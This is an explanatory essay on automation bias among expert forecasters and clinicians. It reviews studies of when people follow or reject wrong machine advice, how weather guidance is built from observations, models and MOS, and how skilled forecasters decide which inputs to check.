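# Automation bias among expert forecasters: when to accept model output and when to check its inputs

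## Automation bias, model guidance and derived quantities

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of looking for evidence oneself, even when other evidence contradicts the advice. Forecasters face this problem daily because most of them now start from a machine's forecast. For example, a weather forecaster might have ten minutes left before the evening deadline and a computer forecast of eight inches of snow for tomorrow. She can publish that figure, lower it to six because the computer overestimated snowfall in the last few storms, or spend the ten minutes checking the temperatures and moisture it is based on before deciding.

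Meteorologists call a machine-produced forecast "guidance" when a human forecaster receives it before the official forecast goes out. An "override" is a change that a person makes to guidance before the forecast is issued. Both terms also apply when a planner receives a computed sales figure for next month, or when someone estimates the chance of a war while looking at a machine's probability.

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, the habit of rejecting or altering automated advice when it would have been better to accept it. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), it commonly starts when people see the system make an error and from then on discount its advice, even where its record is plainly better than their own.

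### The origin of the idea in aviation

Research on automation bias began with pilots. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) noted that by the mid-1990s flight computers flew the aircraft, worked out fuel-efficient routes, diagnosed malfunctions, and recommended or carried out decisions. They studied how a crew's own vigilance changed once a computer did so much of the watching. In a 1998 study of pilots flying simulated scenarios, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined automation bias as the errors that arise when people use automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The heuristic, or mental shortcut, is to read the computer's message without checking the instruments it is supposed to summarise.

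In *Automation*, her final report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, either without verifying it or despite other sources that contradict it. In one simulated engine fire, an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, and most of them did. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system failed to flag it, as when an aircraft drifts off its altitude, no alert sounds, and the pilot does not look at the altimeter. A forecaster commits a commission error if she publishes a model's forecast of eight inches of snow while a thermometer reading on her other screen points to rain. She commits an omission error if the warning software fails to flag freezing rain and she therefore never looks for it.

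Complacency is an older term for a related fault, in which people detect fewer malfunctions when a machine does the monitoring than when they do it themselves. Authors differ on where to draw the line between the two terms. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, use "automation bias" for errors that follow wrong advice and "complacency" for errors that follow missing advice, while Mosier and Skitka count both as automation bias.

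Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on complacency and automation bias and argued that the two are overlapping results of how people allocate attention. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for the operator's attention. When the machine has been right for weeks, the operator turns to more pressing tasks instead of monitoring it. On most days nothing bad follows, which makes it easier to look away the next time. An operator can also look straight at the right gauge and not take in that it contradicts the computer. On this account, automation bias comes partly from where attention goes and only partly from what people believe about computers. Competition between tasks cannot be the whole explanation, though. Jovchevski and colleagues point to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found automation bias in work such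 as reading scans and heart traces, where people had no second task.

A rival explanation is that people trust the machine to be more reliable than it is. The two explanations lead to different remedies. If the forecaster never looked at the contrary thermometer reading, moving it to the middle of her screen should help. If she saw it but gave it too little weight, a more prominent display will change little, and she needs to understand better when the computer fails. Parasuraman and Manzey found little evidence on which of the two causes commission errors.

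### From observation to issued forecast

Pilots can often find evidence that an automated system is wrong by looking at another gauge. This is harder for forecasters, because several calculations separate the number on the screen from any instrument measurement. For snowfall, observations set the starting conditions for a weather model, and a statistical correction adjusts the model's output. The snowfall total is then calculated from the corrected output and used in the public forecast.

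The observations come from thermometers, weather balloons, radar, aircraft and satellites, all of which have gaps and faults. Balloon stations may lie a couple of hundred miles apart, and most launch only twice a day. Suppose a layer of air a mile above the forecaster's town is just warm enough to melt falling snow, but it lies between two balloon sites and neither balloon passes through it.

A weather model needs a starting temperature, wind and humidity at every point of a three-dimensional grid, but observations are scattered. A program produces these starting conditions by blending the latest readings with the model's previous short-range forecast, giving more weight to whichever tends to have smaller errors. This step can introduce errors by rejecting a correct reading that differs too much from the previous forecast, or by spreading a bad reading to neighbouring points. It also hides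 gaps in the observations. The finished map looks equally smooth and complete over regions with many stations and regions with hardly any, so the missing warm layer does not show up as a gap.

The numerical weather model, a computer program, then applies the physics of moving air, heat and water to every grid box, calculates the state of the atmosphere a short time later, and repeats the step until it reaches tomorrow. Some processes, such as the growth of snowflakes, are far smaller than a grid box, so the model uses approximate formulas for them. It also represents hills as smoother than they are, and small errors in the starting conditions grow as the steps accumulate. These problems are hard to notice because the model's output is consistent with itself. Without the warm layer, the model produces snow, along with cloud, wind and surface temperature that all suit a snowstorm. A forecaster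 who compares one of the model's maps with another will find that they agree, but this is because they come from the same calculation.

An ensemble shows some of the uncertainty in a forecast. Forecasters run the model many times from slightly different starting conditions, or run several models, and compare how widely the results vary. If the members range from one inch to fourteen, a forecast of eight inches deserves little confidence. If they all fall between seven and nine, small changes in the starting conditions make little difference to the outcome. But a narrow spread doesn't rule out a fault that all the members share. For example, members that start from the same sparse observations can all lack the same warm layer.

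Next comes post-processing, the statistical correction of raw model output by means of the model's past errors. The classic method is model output statistics, or MOS. It uses regression, a technique for finding the weights with which one set of numbers best predicts another. Statisticians take several seasons of old model forecasts, match them with what a particular station later measured, and fit an equation such as

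T = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where T is the temperature at the station, the x terms are model outputs such as temperature, humidity and wind, and a and the b terms are the fitted weights. If the model has run three degrees too cold in a certain valley on clear nights, the equation will add back roughly three degrees.

MOS can correct only errors that repeat. Weights fitted to earlier winters can't correct for the unseen warm layer, which is specific to today's forecast. A change to the model can also make the old weights add error, because they still correct a fault that the new version no longer has. An experienced forecaster might have questioned a raw value that looked odd for the place, but regression pulls doubtful forecasts towards the station's usual range, so the value she sees looks ordinary whether or not the inputs were sound.

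Snowfall itself is a derived quantity, a number calculated from other measured or forecast numbers. In the simplest version,

snow depth = liquid water × snow-to-liquid ratio,

where the ratio is the depth of snow that one inch of water makes. With 0.8 inches of water and a ratio of 10, the answer is eight inches. With 0.5 inches of water and a ratio of 16 it is also eight inches, from a drier and fluffier storm. Two wrong inputs can therefore give a correct total, and the total alone will not reveal it. If the warm layer melts half of the snow on its way down, only 0.4 inches of the water arrives as snow and the true depth is nearer four inches. The figure of eight carries no trace of the assumption that all of the water would fall as snow.

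In the last step, the forecaster turns the number into words or a range, perhaps "6 to 10 inches", and may adjust it to match a neighbouring office's forecast. The errors at this step are human. The forecaster may mistype a figure, use one from an earlier model run, or compromise with a neighbouring office whose forecast was wrong. Neither readers nor the forecaster on the next shift, who may well start from the published range, can tell whether it reflects the spread of an ensemble or an office habit.

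### Accepting, adjusting and checking

At the deadline, a forecaster can issue the guidance unchanged (verbatim acceptance), raise or lower the final number based on experience, caution or a memory of recent storms (adjusting by feel), or check the underlying inputs. Checking means going back to the observations, assumptions and intermediate values behind the number and comparing at least one of them with evidence that the model did not produce. For a snowfall forecast, the forecaster could compare a pilot's report of the temperature a mile up with the model's temperature at that height.

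Adjusting a forecast adds no information about whether its inputs are right, but it is easily mistaken for checking because both take effort and can change the forecast. Suppose a forecaster cuts predicted snowfall from eight inches to six without checking for a warm layer. If the layer is there, six is still too high, and if the air is cold all the way down, she may have spoiled a good forecast. Adjusting by feel can also correct the same error twice. A forecaster who knows that the raw model runs three degrees cold in the valley might add three degrees to a MOS temperature that already includes this correction, making the forecast three degrees too warm.

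Checking the guidance often leads to no change. If the pilot's report matches the model and the air is cold enough, the forecaster issues the model's eight inches of snow unchanged. In the archive, this forecast is identical to one that a colleague passed along unread, a practice the American meteorologist Leonard Snellman warned against in 1977. The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of how often forecasters examine the guidance.

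### When following the machine is not bias

Careful work can leave a forecast unchanged, so agreement with a machine is not enough to show bias. In Jovchevski and colleagues' analysis, automation bias requires that evidence against the advice existed and that the person had access to it. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction has made an error, but it may be automation bias only if available evidence, such as a visible instrument reading, contradicted the instruction.

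Under their test, evidence counts as accessible if someone with the expertise the job requires could, with their best effort, have recognised that it conflicted with the advice. It does not count if reaching it would have taken unreasonable effort, for example because of bad design or an impossible workload. For a forecaster with ten minutes, a balloon reading one click away is accessible, but a fresh run of the model is not.

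Among the cases that remain, they separate weak from strong automation bias. The bias is weak if the forecaster never opens the balloon reading, which they regard as a kind of negligence. It is strong if she opens it, sees the warm layer, and publishes eight inches anyway because the computer is usually right. The strong form troubles them because she defers to the computer's output over her own judgement simply because of where it came from. They accept that deference may be rational, and that human intervention might even be undesirable, where a system reliably and clearly outperforms people at a task whose results people cannot verify in reasonable time.

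An anonymous reviewer suggested to them that people who abandon their own view for the machine's may just be unsure of themselves, in which case deferring is sensible and strong automation bias hardly exists. They reply that whether trust in a system is well placed depends on results, not on the person's confidence. To illustrate the strong form, they cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which pathologists dropped their own estimate for a computer's 67 times. Switching helped the pathologists in 29 cases and hurt them in 38, and the 38 are counted as bias. The problem with this method is that two pathologists who reasoned identically can be classified differently, depending on whether the computer happened to be right.

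Another of their examples is more convincing. A loan officer thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy. He knows the scoring system was trained on too few such applicants, but he follows its high-risk label anyway. We can see his mistake before anyone learns whether the applicant repays. Forecasters, too, are better judged by what the available evidence supported when they issued the forecast than by how the forecast turned out.

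Much of the research on AI advice defines reliance by outcomes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, gives the usual definitions of over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). By those definitions, a forecaster over-relies whenever she follows guidance that turns out wrong, even if no one could have known it was wrong. The definitions are useful for measuring reliance over many forecasts, but they do not show that any single decision was bad.

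Following good advice improves results over many forecasts. In one of Skitka's laboratory flight tasks, students with a monitoring aid handled about 89 of 100 events correctly, against about 84 for students without it, even though the aid also led them into errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received AI advice that was right in 75% of trials, and their overrides were more than twice as likely to add an error as to remove one. Overriding such advice at random would reject three correct answers for every wrong one. In the same study, some ways of presenting the advice led people to follow it more often. Their results improved because the advice was mostly right, but they became no better at telling good advice from bad.

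*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a stricter measure. It defines a person's level of reliance as

γ = Pr[a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H],

the probability that the final choice, a, is the machine's recommendation, y^AI, given that the machine and a human recommender, y^H, disagree. Cases of agreement drop out, since a forecaster who would have said eight inches anyway reveals nothing by publishing eight. The measure needs a human answer formed separately from the machine's, and daily forecasting seldom leaves one behind, because the guidance is on the screen before the forecaster has a number of her own. An experimenter can ask for that number first, or can plant advice that is known to be wrong and leave the contrary evidence in plain view.

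## Experiments that gave experts wrong machine advice

To measure over-reliance, researchers use cases whose right answers they already know and attach wrong advice to some of them. They do this because in ordinary work nobody knows, when a decision is made, which of the computer's outputs are wrong, and records seldom include what the forecaster would have said without the computer.

To measure automation bias, an experiment that gives people wrong advice also needs answers made without that advice for comparison. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging study, gave trainee doctors some wrong AI interpretations and counted a trainee as biased whenever the trainee's answer matched the wrong one. Some trainees might have made the same mistake without the AI.

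Most of these experiments tested people who classify or diagnose, though some tested people who forecast world events. A tumour is already in the image when a pathologist looks at it, but a weather forecaster has to predict snow that hasn't fallen yet, and the evidence may be incomplete however hard they look. Weather forecasters also usually learn within a day or two whether they were right, so they have more chances to discover where their guidance fails. The percentages below are therefore poor estimates of how often forecasters rely too much on machine advice. Comparisons within a single experiment, such as novices against veterans or hurried against unhurried work, are more likely to apply to forecasters.

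### Cadets identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Each person had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile by checking its wing taper, wing tips and tail against a guide.

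After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. They gave an answer, saw a recommendation labeled as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and then kept or changed their answer. Half of the recommendations were wrong. In about one round in nine, the control condition, participants got no recommendation and no chance to revise, so the experiment can't show how many would have changed their answers after a second look alone.

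The researchers measured automation bias only in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These percentages are low partly because the totals include rounds in which the AI was right, about half of them. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, adjusted for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

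The cause of the gap is unclear. In the practice rounds the public got 52% right, about what guessing would give, while cadets got 77%. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice, so skill may explain part of the gap. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably helped, though they say they cannot prove it. In their analysis, a person's background in AI did not predict errors, which is some evidence against the idea that lessons about AI made the difference. Timing may also have mattered, since the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

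It is also unclear whether the bias is specific to machines. Across all rounds, cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time after advice from the AI and 6.1% after advice from the human analyst. The public's rates were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the experiment may mostly have measured how readily people take advice from anyone.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, which would make needless rejection far more common than over-reliance. This figure is probably a result of how they counted. Each of the 236 cadets had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which gives about 524 rounds with advice. The analysis has 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, saw the AI agree and kept the answer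 would have been counted as rejecting correct advice. The experiment gives a usable figure for how often cadets followed wrong advice, but not for how often they rejected correct advice.

Real guidance is wrong far less than half the time, which may make over-reliance worse. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's review, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when their automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Forecasters whose guidance has been good all winter may therefore be less alert than cadets who have just watched the AI fail.

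### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

The pathology experiment is closer to forecasting because the experts had to give a number. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, over half of them with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked without AI, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

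The wrong advice in this case came from a working cell detector, not from planted errors. The AI did well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because the images came from three collections and it had trained on only one. The experts' average error still fell when they used the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown.

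The researchers counted automation bias using a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the minimum that a common DNA test needs. A case counted if an expert had been on the correct side of the cut-off alone but moved to the wrong side in the second round, in agreement with the AI. This happened in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, and these are the harmful switches that Jovchevski and colleagues cite. As with the cadets, the 560 estimates include cases in which the AI was right, so the rate must be higher among cases in which it was wrong.

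Time pressure did not make these harmful switches more frequent, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. But their average error was larger under the countdown, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4. With only 19 cases in each condition, the researchers did not test whether this difference could be due to chance.

They also measured anchoring, the pull of a number that someone has already seen on that person's own estimate. They fitted an equation to all 560 estimates:

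final estimate = constant + 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate.

In the equation, an AI estimate 20 points higher corresponds to a final estimate about 9 points higher. Under the countdown, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the expert's own fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The AI's estimate influenced experts less when it was worse than their own, but it still influenced them.

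When two estimates are independent and about equally good, their average will usually be more accurate than either one, so giving the AI a weight near one half can be reasonable. The harm comes from giving it about the same weight on an image it has plainly miscounted as on one it has counted well.

The bigger problem is that the AI round always came second, and no group judged the images twice without help. Experts are known to disagree widely on this task, and the same expert may give a different estimate two weeks later. Suppose an image contains 20% tumour cells, and an expert estimates 23% the first time and 27% the second. If the AI's estimate is also above 25%, the study counts this as automation bias, although the expert may have ignored the AI. The anchoring weight has a similar weakness. Where the AI is right, an expert who looks at the image again will tend to move towards its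 figure, because both are estimating the same cells. Some of the 7% and the 0.44 may therefore be ordinary inconsistency and second thoughts.

Rosbach and colleagues describe the experts as reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the AI was right. They don't report how often the experts rejected correct advice.

### Radiologists reading mammograms

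An earlier experiment found a much larger effect. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which runs from normal to highly suspicious of cancer. The readers believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the readers rated correctly:

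| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares readers' results when the AI's suggestion was right with their results when it was wrong, not with their results when working alone. Part of each fall therefore comes from losing useful help, and wrong suggestions probably do less harm relative to unaided reading than the table implies. The three groups also look strikingly similar in the middle column. An inexperienced reader can match a veteran by copying a correct suggestion, so differences in skill may stay hidden until the suggestion is wrong. A manager who judged forecasters only on days when the guidance was good would have the same trouble telling them apart.

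In a later mammography study, the AI sometimes indicated no cancer in images that contained it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a radiology trade press article, gives the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) as 39% in these cases, down from 71%. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these cases less often and for less time. The radiologists made the same kind of omission error as the forecaster whose software fails to flag freezing rain. The eye-tracking result supports Parasuraman and Manzey's view that attention is part of the problem, because the radiologists were not simply seeing the cancer and deferring to the computer.

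### Expertise, incentive and difficulty

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) gives a more reassuring picture of experts. It covers studies of explainable AI, meaning systems that give reasons or evidence for their recommendations. Nine of the studies found automation bias and four did not. Of the nine, five used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend, and two used people with relevant training on tasks unlike their work, such as labelling medical articles by topic. Three studies of experts doing realistic versions of their own work found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias also tested experts on realistic versions of their own work.

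Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that a large part of the bias comes from participants who have no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. Their tally can't establish this because it is small, its groups add up to ten studies instead of nine, and it records whether studies found bias without pooling effect sizes. The experts also differed from the online workers in knowledge and task as well as motivation. Dratsch's radiologists were reading mammograms, a task from their own profession, yet even the most experienced group misread more than half of the cases that came with a wrong label.

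Studies that compare people on the same task give better evidence about expertise. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as normal in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 for the same scans without the AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 without the AI to 14 with it, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With so few readers, one careful, very experienced reader could account for much of the difference, but the direction agrees with the mammography results. Rosbach and colleagues also found that experts with more years in the field moved less towards the AI's advice. Their measure combines good and bad advice, though, so those experts may also have made less use of the AI when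 it was right.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions on a labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, and when they had more favourable attitudes towards AI. Incentives to be accurate are unlikely to explain the West Point result, because the cadets earned a bonus of 0.1% of their course points for finishing the survey, whatever they answered.

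Difficulty is the hardest of the three to separate from the others, because a task that is hard for a novice may be easy for a veteran. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, an AI assistant in one pathology study improved readers' overall performance but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people depend more on AI as the number of variables grows, and that in most studies that found automation bias, participants made predictions rather than diagnoses. Predictions often depend on facts missing from the data.

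These results suggest that experience helps mainly when it lets someone see that the advice is wrong, and that effort affects whether they look. The survey's findings on experts are only partly reassuring for weather forecasters. Forecasters work on a familiar task with frequent feedback, but they also make predictions from incomplete data, often in a hurry, and even a veteran can't recognise a missing warm layer from a map that looks normal.

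### Remedies and their cost to good advice

A remedy that makes people doubt all advice will lead them to follow less wrong advice, but also to reject more correct advice. Suppose guidance is right on 90 days out of 100, and a forecaster follows it on six of the ten days when it is wrong. A new rule cuts those six errors to three, but it also leads her to reject correct guidance on five of the other 90 days and get those forecasts wrong. She now makes two more errors than before. Judging a remedy therefore requires counting both kinds of error, and few studies report both.

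Deciding before seeing the advice has the most support as a safeguard. In studies that Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed, people who formed a view before seeing the AI's recommendation relied on it less, used it more appropriately and made more accurate decisions. The survey doesn't give the size of the improvement or distinguish following wrong advice from rejecting right advice. Answering first also doesn't remove the problem, since the cadets and pathologists all did so and some still gave up correct answers.

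Experts who make their own forecast before seeing the machine's may reject more good advice. Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025) argue in *Not So Averse After All* that people who have worked on a forecast feel that it belongs to them and resist giving it up, whatever the source of the alternative. In their two experiments, business practitioners made forecasts using two ready-made ones, one from a person and the other from either a second person or an algorithm. They showed very little algorithm aversion. That fits the argument, but no group made its own forecast first, so the experiments can't show how much good advice such a group would have rejected.

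When experts answer before seeing the machine's advice, researchers can tell what they changed afterward. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms, saw the AI's output, and gave reasons for any revision. When they changed a rating, they cited an overlooked finding about as often as they cited greater trust in the AI. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason they gave. Readers return to the image for an overlooked finding, but greater trust in the AI may reassure them without another look.

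Evidence on accountability is thinner. Bengio and colleagues list it among remedies that researchers have proposed for older kinds of automation, and Dratsch, in comments published by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), said that making users feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias. Neither source reports how much accountability changes how often people follow wrong advice or reject right advice. Whether it makes them reject right advice more or less often may depend on what they expect to be blamed for. Forecasters have a reason to leave the guidance alone if they must justify every departure from it, but a reason to check it if they must justify every bad forecast. Kotzian and colleagues tested a related pressure by having participants pass their forecasts to a superior. Many participants assumed that the superior would be more sceptical of algorithms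 than they were, but this did not affect how much they used the algorithms.

Explanations have mixed results. In Kotzian and colleagues' experiments, an explanation slightly increased the use of a forecast, by about as much for a human source as for an algorithm. People who use all advice more will follow more wrong advice as well as more right advice, and the experiments do not show that explanations helped participants tell right advice from wrong. Ziadeh and Knoche also found mixed results in other studies. In one, a description of a model's training data and known weaknesses reduced automation bias, but others found no effect from such general information. Rosbach's pathologists could see which cells the AI had detected, along with example images that explained its reasoning, and still made their 38 harmful switches. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti in which the most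 effective designs encouraged people to verify the output independently. For a snowfall forecast, that might mean showing the balloon temperature beside the model's temperature instead of explaining why the model predicts snow.

Displayed confidence can change how much people rely on advice without helping them choose when to rely on it. In the West Point experiment, participants saw some sources described as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds with the first description and 4.6% with the second, while members of the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate with either (11.7% and 11.4%). But the researchers had assigned the descriptions at random, so advice from a "tested" source was no more likely to be right. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as good calibration, which it would be if the descriptions were true.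 Here, the "tested" description could only have encouraged switching to right and wrong advice alike, and the published rates do not separate the two.

Warnings can also fail. The review for sonographers describes an experiment in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable. Such a general warning doesn't identify which cases need checking. Dratsch has suggested showing a probability for each output instead, which would let a reader concentrate on the doubtful ones. That would reduce both kinds of error only if the system gave low probabilities to the cases it got wrong.

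## How weather forecasters decide which guidance to check

Since the 1970s, when computer guidance became good enough to publish unchanged, meteorologists have argued about how forecasters should decide which guidance to doubt. Telling forecasters that guidance is sometimes wrong doesn't help them decide which numbers to doubt in a particular forecast.

### Snellman and "meteorological cancer"

Leonard Snellman ran the scientific services division of the US National Weather Service's Western Region. In a January 1977 talk to the American Meteorological Society, published that year as *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*, he warned that a forecaster could now come to work, accept the output of the weather model and of MOS, "put this into words, and go home". He said many did so without once using their own knowledge of meteorology, and he called the practice "meteorological cancer"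 because it was spreading slowly.

Snellman put much of the blame on managers, some of whom wanted forecasters to work only on the first few hours of the forecast and use MOS for the rest. Forecasters also had little reason to depart from the guidance, because they usually got criticism if they did so and were wrong but seldom got praise if they were right.

He objected to treating guidance as a finished product, not to automation itself. *The Man-Machine Mix in Applied Weather Forecasting in the 1970s*, which his division published in 1969, credited better forecasts to the change from purely manual work to work shared with computers. In 1977 he reminded his audience that many experienced forecasters of the late 1950s had wrongly expected computer models never to produce a decent forecast.

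Snellman's evidence that the habit was harming forecasts was weak, as he partly admitted. The national centre's 30-hour weather maps had improved sharply after 1958, when its forecasters began to receive computer output in time to use it, but stopped improving after 1969. He thought forecasters might have become so impressed by the computer that they contributed less. But he pointed out that the centre had introduced no significantly better model since 1966, and that people may have reached the limit of what they could add to the old one. He suspected both explanations were partly true. Forecasts for Chicago got slightly worse over six years and then recovered. He said the same habit could explain the decline, and improvements in MOS the recovery.

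Snellman's own region provided a better test. From December 1975 it compared each office's rain probabilities with those from MOS, ranked the offices by how much they had improved on MOS, and circulated the results every week. The forecasters' lead over MOS, which had been shrinking for several years, grew that winter. Snellman concluded that forecasters could beat the guidance if they were motivated to try. But the programme had run for only one winter, and he had no comparison group because every office in the region took part. The scores also can't show whether forecasters checked more of the inputs or just got better at adjusting the final number.

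San Francisco's office ranked first, and Snellman gave part of the credit to film loops of satellite pictures that its forecasters could watch continually. He wanted other offices to have similar tools, including quick access to recent forecast errors and to past weather patterns that had led to dangerous conditions. He also proposed that the office computer display each MOS forecast with the sequence of values that went into it. A forecaster who doubted a MOS temperature could then see which value had produced it and compare that value with an observation.

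### Starting from observations or from the model

*Competence in Weather Forecasting* (Pliske, Crandall and Klein, 2004) drew on interviews in which US Air Force forecasters described difficult forecasts they had made. The psychologists coded these accounts, grouped the forecasters by skill, and called the most skilled "intuitive-based scientists". These forecasters used observations to work out what the atmosphere was doing and identify the day's main difficulty before they turned to the computer models. Less skilled forecasters tended to follow a fixed routine and relied more heavily on the models' answer. EUMETSAT, the European weather-satellite organisation, uses the chapter in a course for teachers and describes its common theme as complex, dynamic mental models. With such a mental model, a forecaster can imagine warm air advancing and ask what happens when it meets the hills.

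For *Strategies in Naturalistic Decision-Making*, Joslyn and Jones (2008) asked a few US Navy forecasters to think aloud while preparing forecasts for an airfield, instead of relying on their memories of the work. The forecasters depended heavily on computer models and used rules of thumb to correct the models' usual errors. These rules save time but, like MOS, can correct only errors that repeat.

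*Minding the Weather* (2017), a book by Hoffman, LaDue and colleagues, brings together many studies of expert forecasters, including Hoffman's interviews and workplace observations at a naval forecasting facility in Florida. The experts it describes use observations to form an explanation of the current weather, test it against the computer's forecast, and return to the observations when the two conflict.

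The order matters because a forecaster who opens the model first has no expectation of her own to compare it with. If she has already seen warm air moving north on the morning's charts, a forecast of heavy snow will look odd. If she sees the forecast first, she may interpret the same charts as consistent with a snowstorm. This fits the laboratory studies in which people relied less on AI after forming their own view.

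The field studies don't prove that starting with observations makes anyone a better forecaster. Interviews record what people remember and choose to tell, and a forecaster who explains her reasoning well may seem more skilled than she is. If researchers group forecasters by their accounts and treat a rich mental picture as a sign of skill, any finding that skilled forecasters have one is circular. Even if the groups are right, experts may start from observations because they already know how to read them, and a novice who copies the routine could learn little from half an hour of looking at charts.

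Skill may also depend on the kind of weather. LaDue (2013) set out to apply the same classification to twelve National Weather Service forecasters who issue storm warnings, and noted that some teams clearly had more experience than others with tornadoes from tropical systems. A forecaster who reasons like a scientist about snow may fall back on procedure in unfamiliar weather. *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process* (2006), by Stuart, Market and colleagues, also separates experience in diagnosing the weather from experience in the mechanics of producing a forecast. A forecaster can have spent twenty years producing forecasts without gaining much experience in diagnosing the weather.

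### Cues that make experts check

No forecaster can examine the inputs behind every number, so experts look for signs that something is wrong. In *Opportunities for Human Forecasters to Improve upon Model Forecasts*, Jascourt and Bua collected examples from their work training US forecasters to use weather models. The Weather Service has since replaced or rebuilt the models they discuss, but forecasters can still look for the same signs.

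The clearest sign that a model needs checking is that its first hours disagree with current observations. On the morning of January 6, 2002, a balloon near Atlanta measured a wind of 100 knots high above the ground, and the main US global model's starting winds were off by about 50 knots over western Georgia. The observations showed a stronger and sharper disturbance than the model contained, which would push snow farther north and west into colder air. Soon afterward a snowstorm began over Pennsylvania and New York. Neither of the two main US models had predicted it, nor had any member of their ensembles, which had all started from poor starting conditions too. The balloon reading showed which way to change the forecast, which even a wide spread among the ensemble members would not have done.

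A mismatch can also come from a faulty instrument, so Jascourt and Bua check it against a different kind of observation or a series of readings over time. They also recommend mapping the difference between each balloon reading and the model's starting value at the same place. These differences should be small and show no large-scale pattern. One large difference may come from a bad sensor, but if a whole row of stations is warmer than the model, the model is probably too cold there. Forecasters' standard workstation software did not include such maps at the time. More recently, *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication* (Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues, 2022) describes forecasters laying satellite data over a model's starting conditions to find areas where those conditions are inaccurate.

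A model can also match a reading and still be wrong in the surrounding area. In one of Jascourt and Bua's cases, aircraft using Dallas-Fort Worth airport recorded low temperatures in a narrow band of rain-cooled air. The program that prepares the model's starting conditions spread those temperatures far outside the rain. A forecaster who compared the model with the aircraft readings would have found good agreement, and she would have needed the radar picture to see that the cold air belonged only in the band.

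When two models disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The forecaster's next step is to find an input on which they differ and compare it with an observation. Averaging the two forecasts skips that step. Agreement is reassuring only if the models could have made different mistakes. New AI models may help with this. The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, is testing WeatherNext 3, a Google model that learns from past weather instead of calculating the physics. According to the Met Office's *Exploring future forecasting* (2026), WeatherNext 3 takes in live satellite data and other observations directly. It may therefore have different starting errors from a physics-based model, although both could still miss weather that no instrument has observed.

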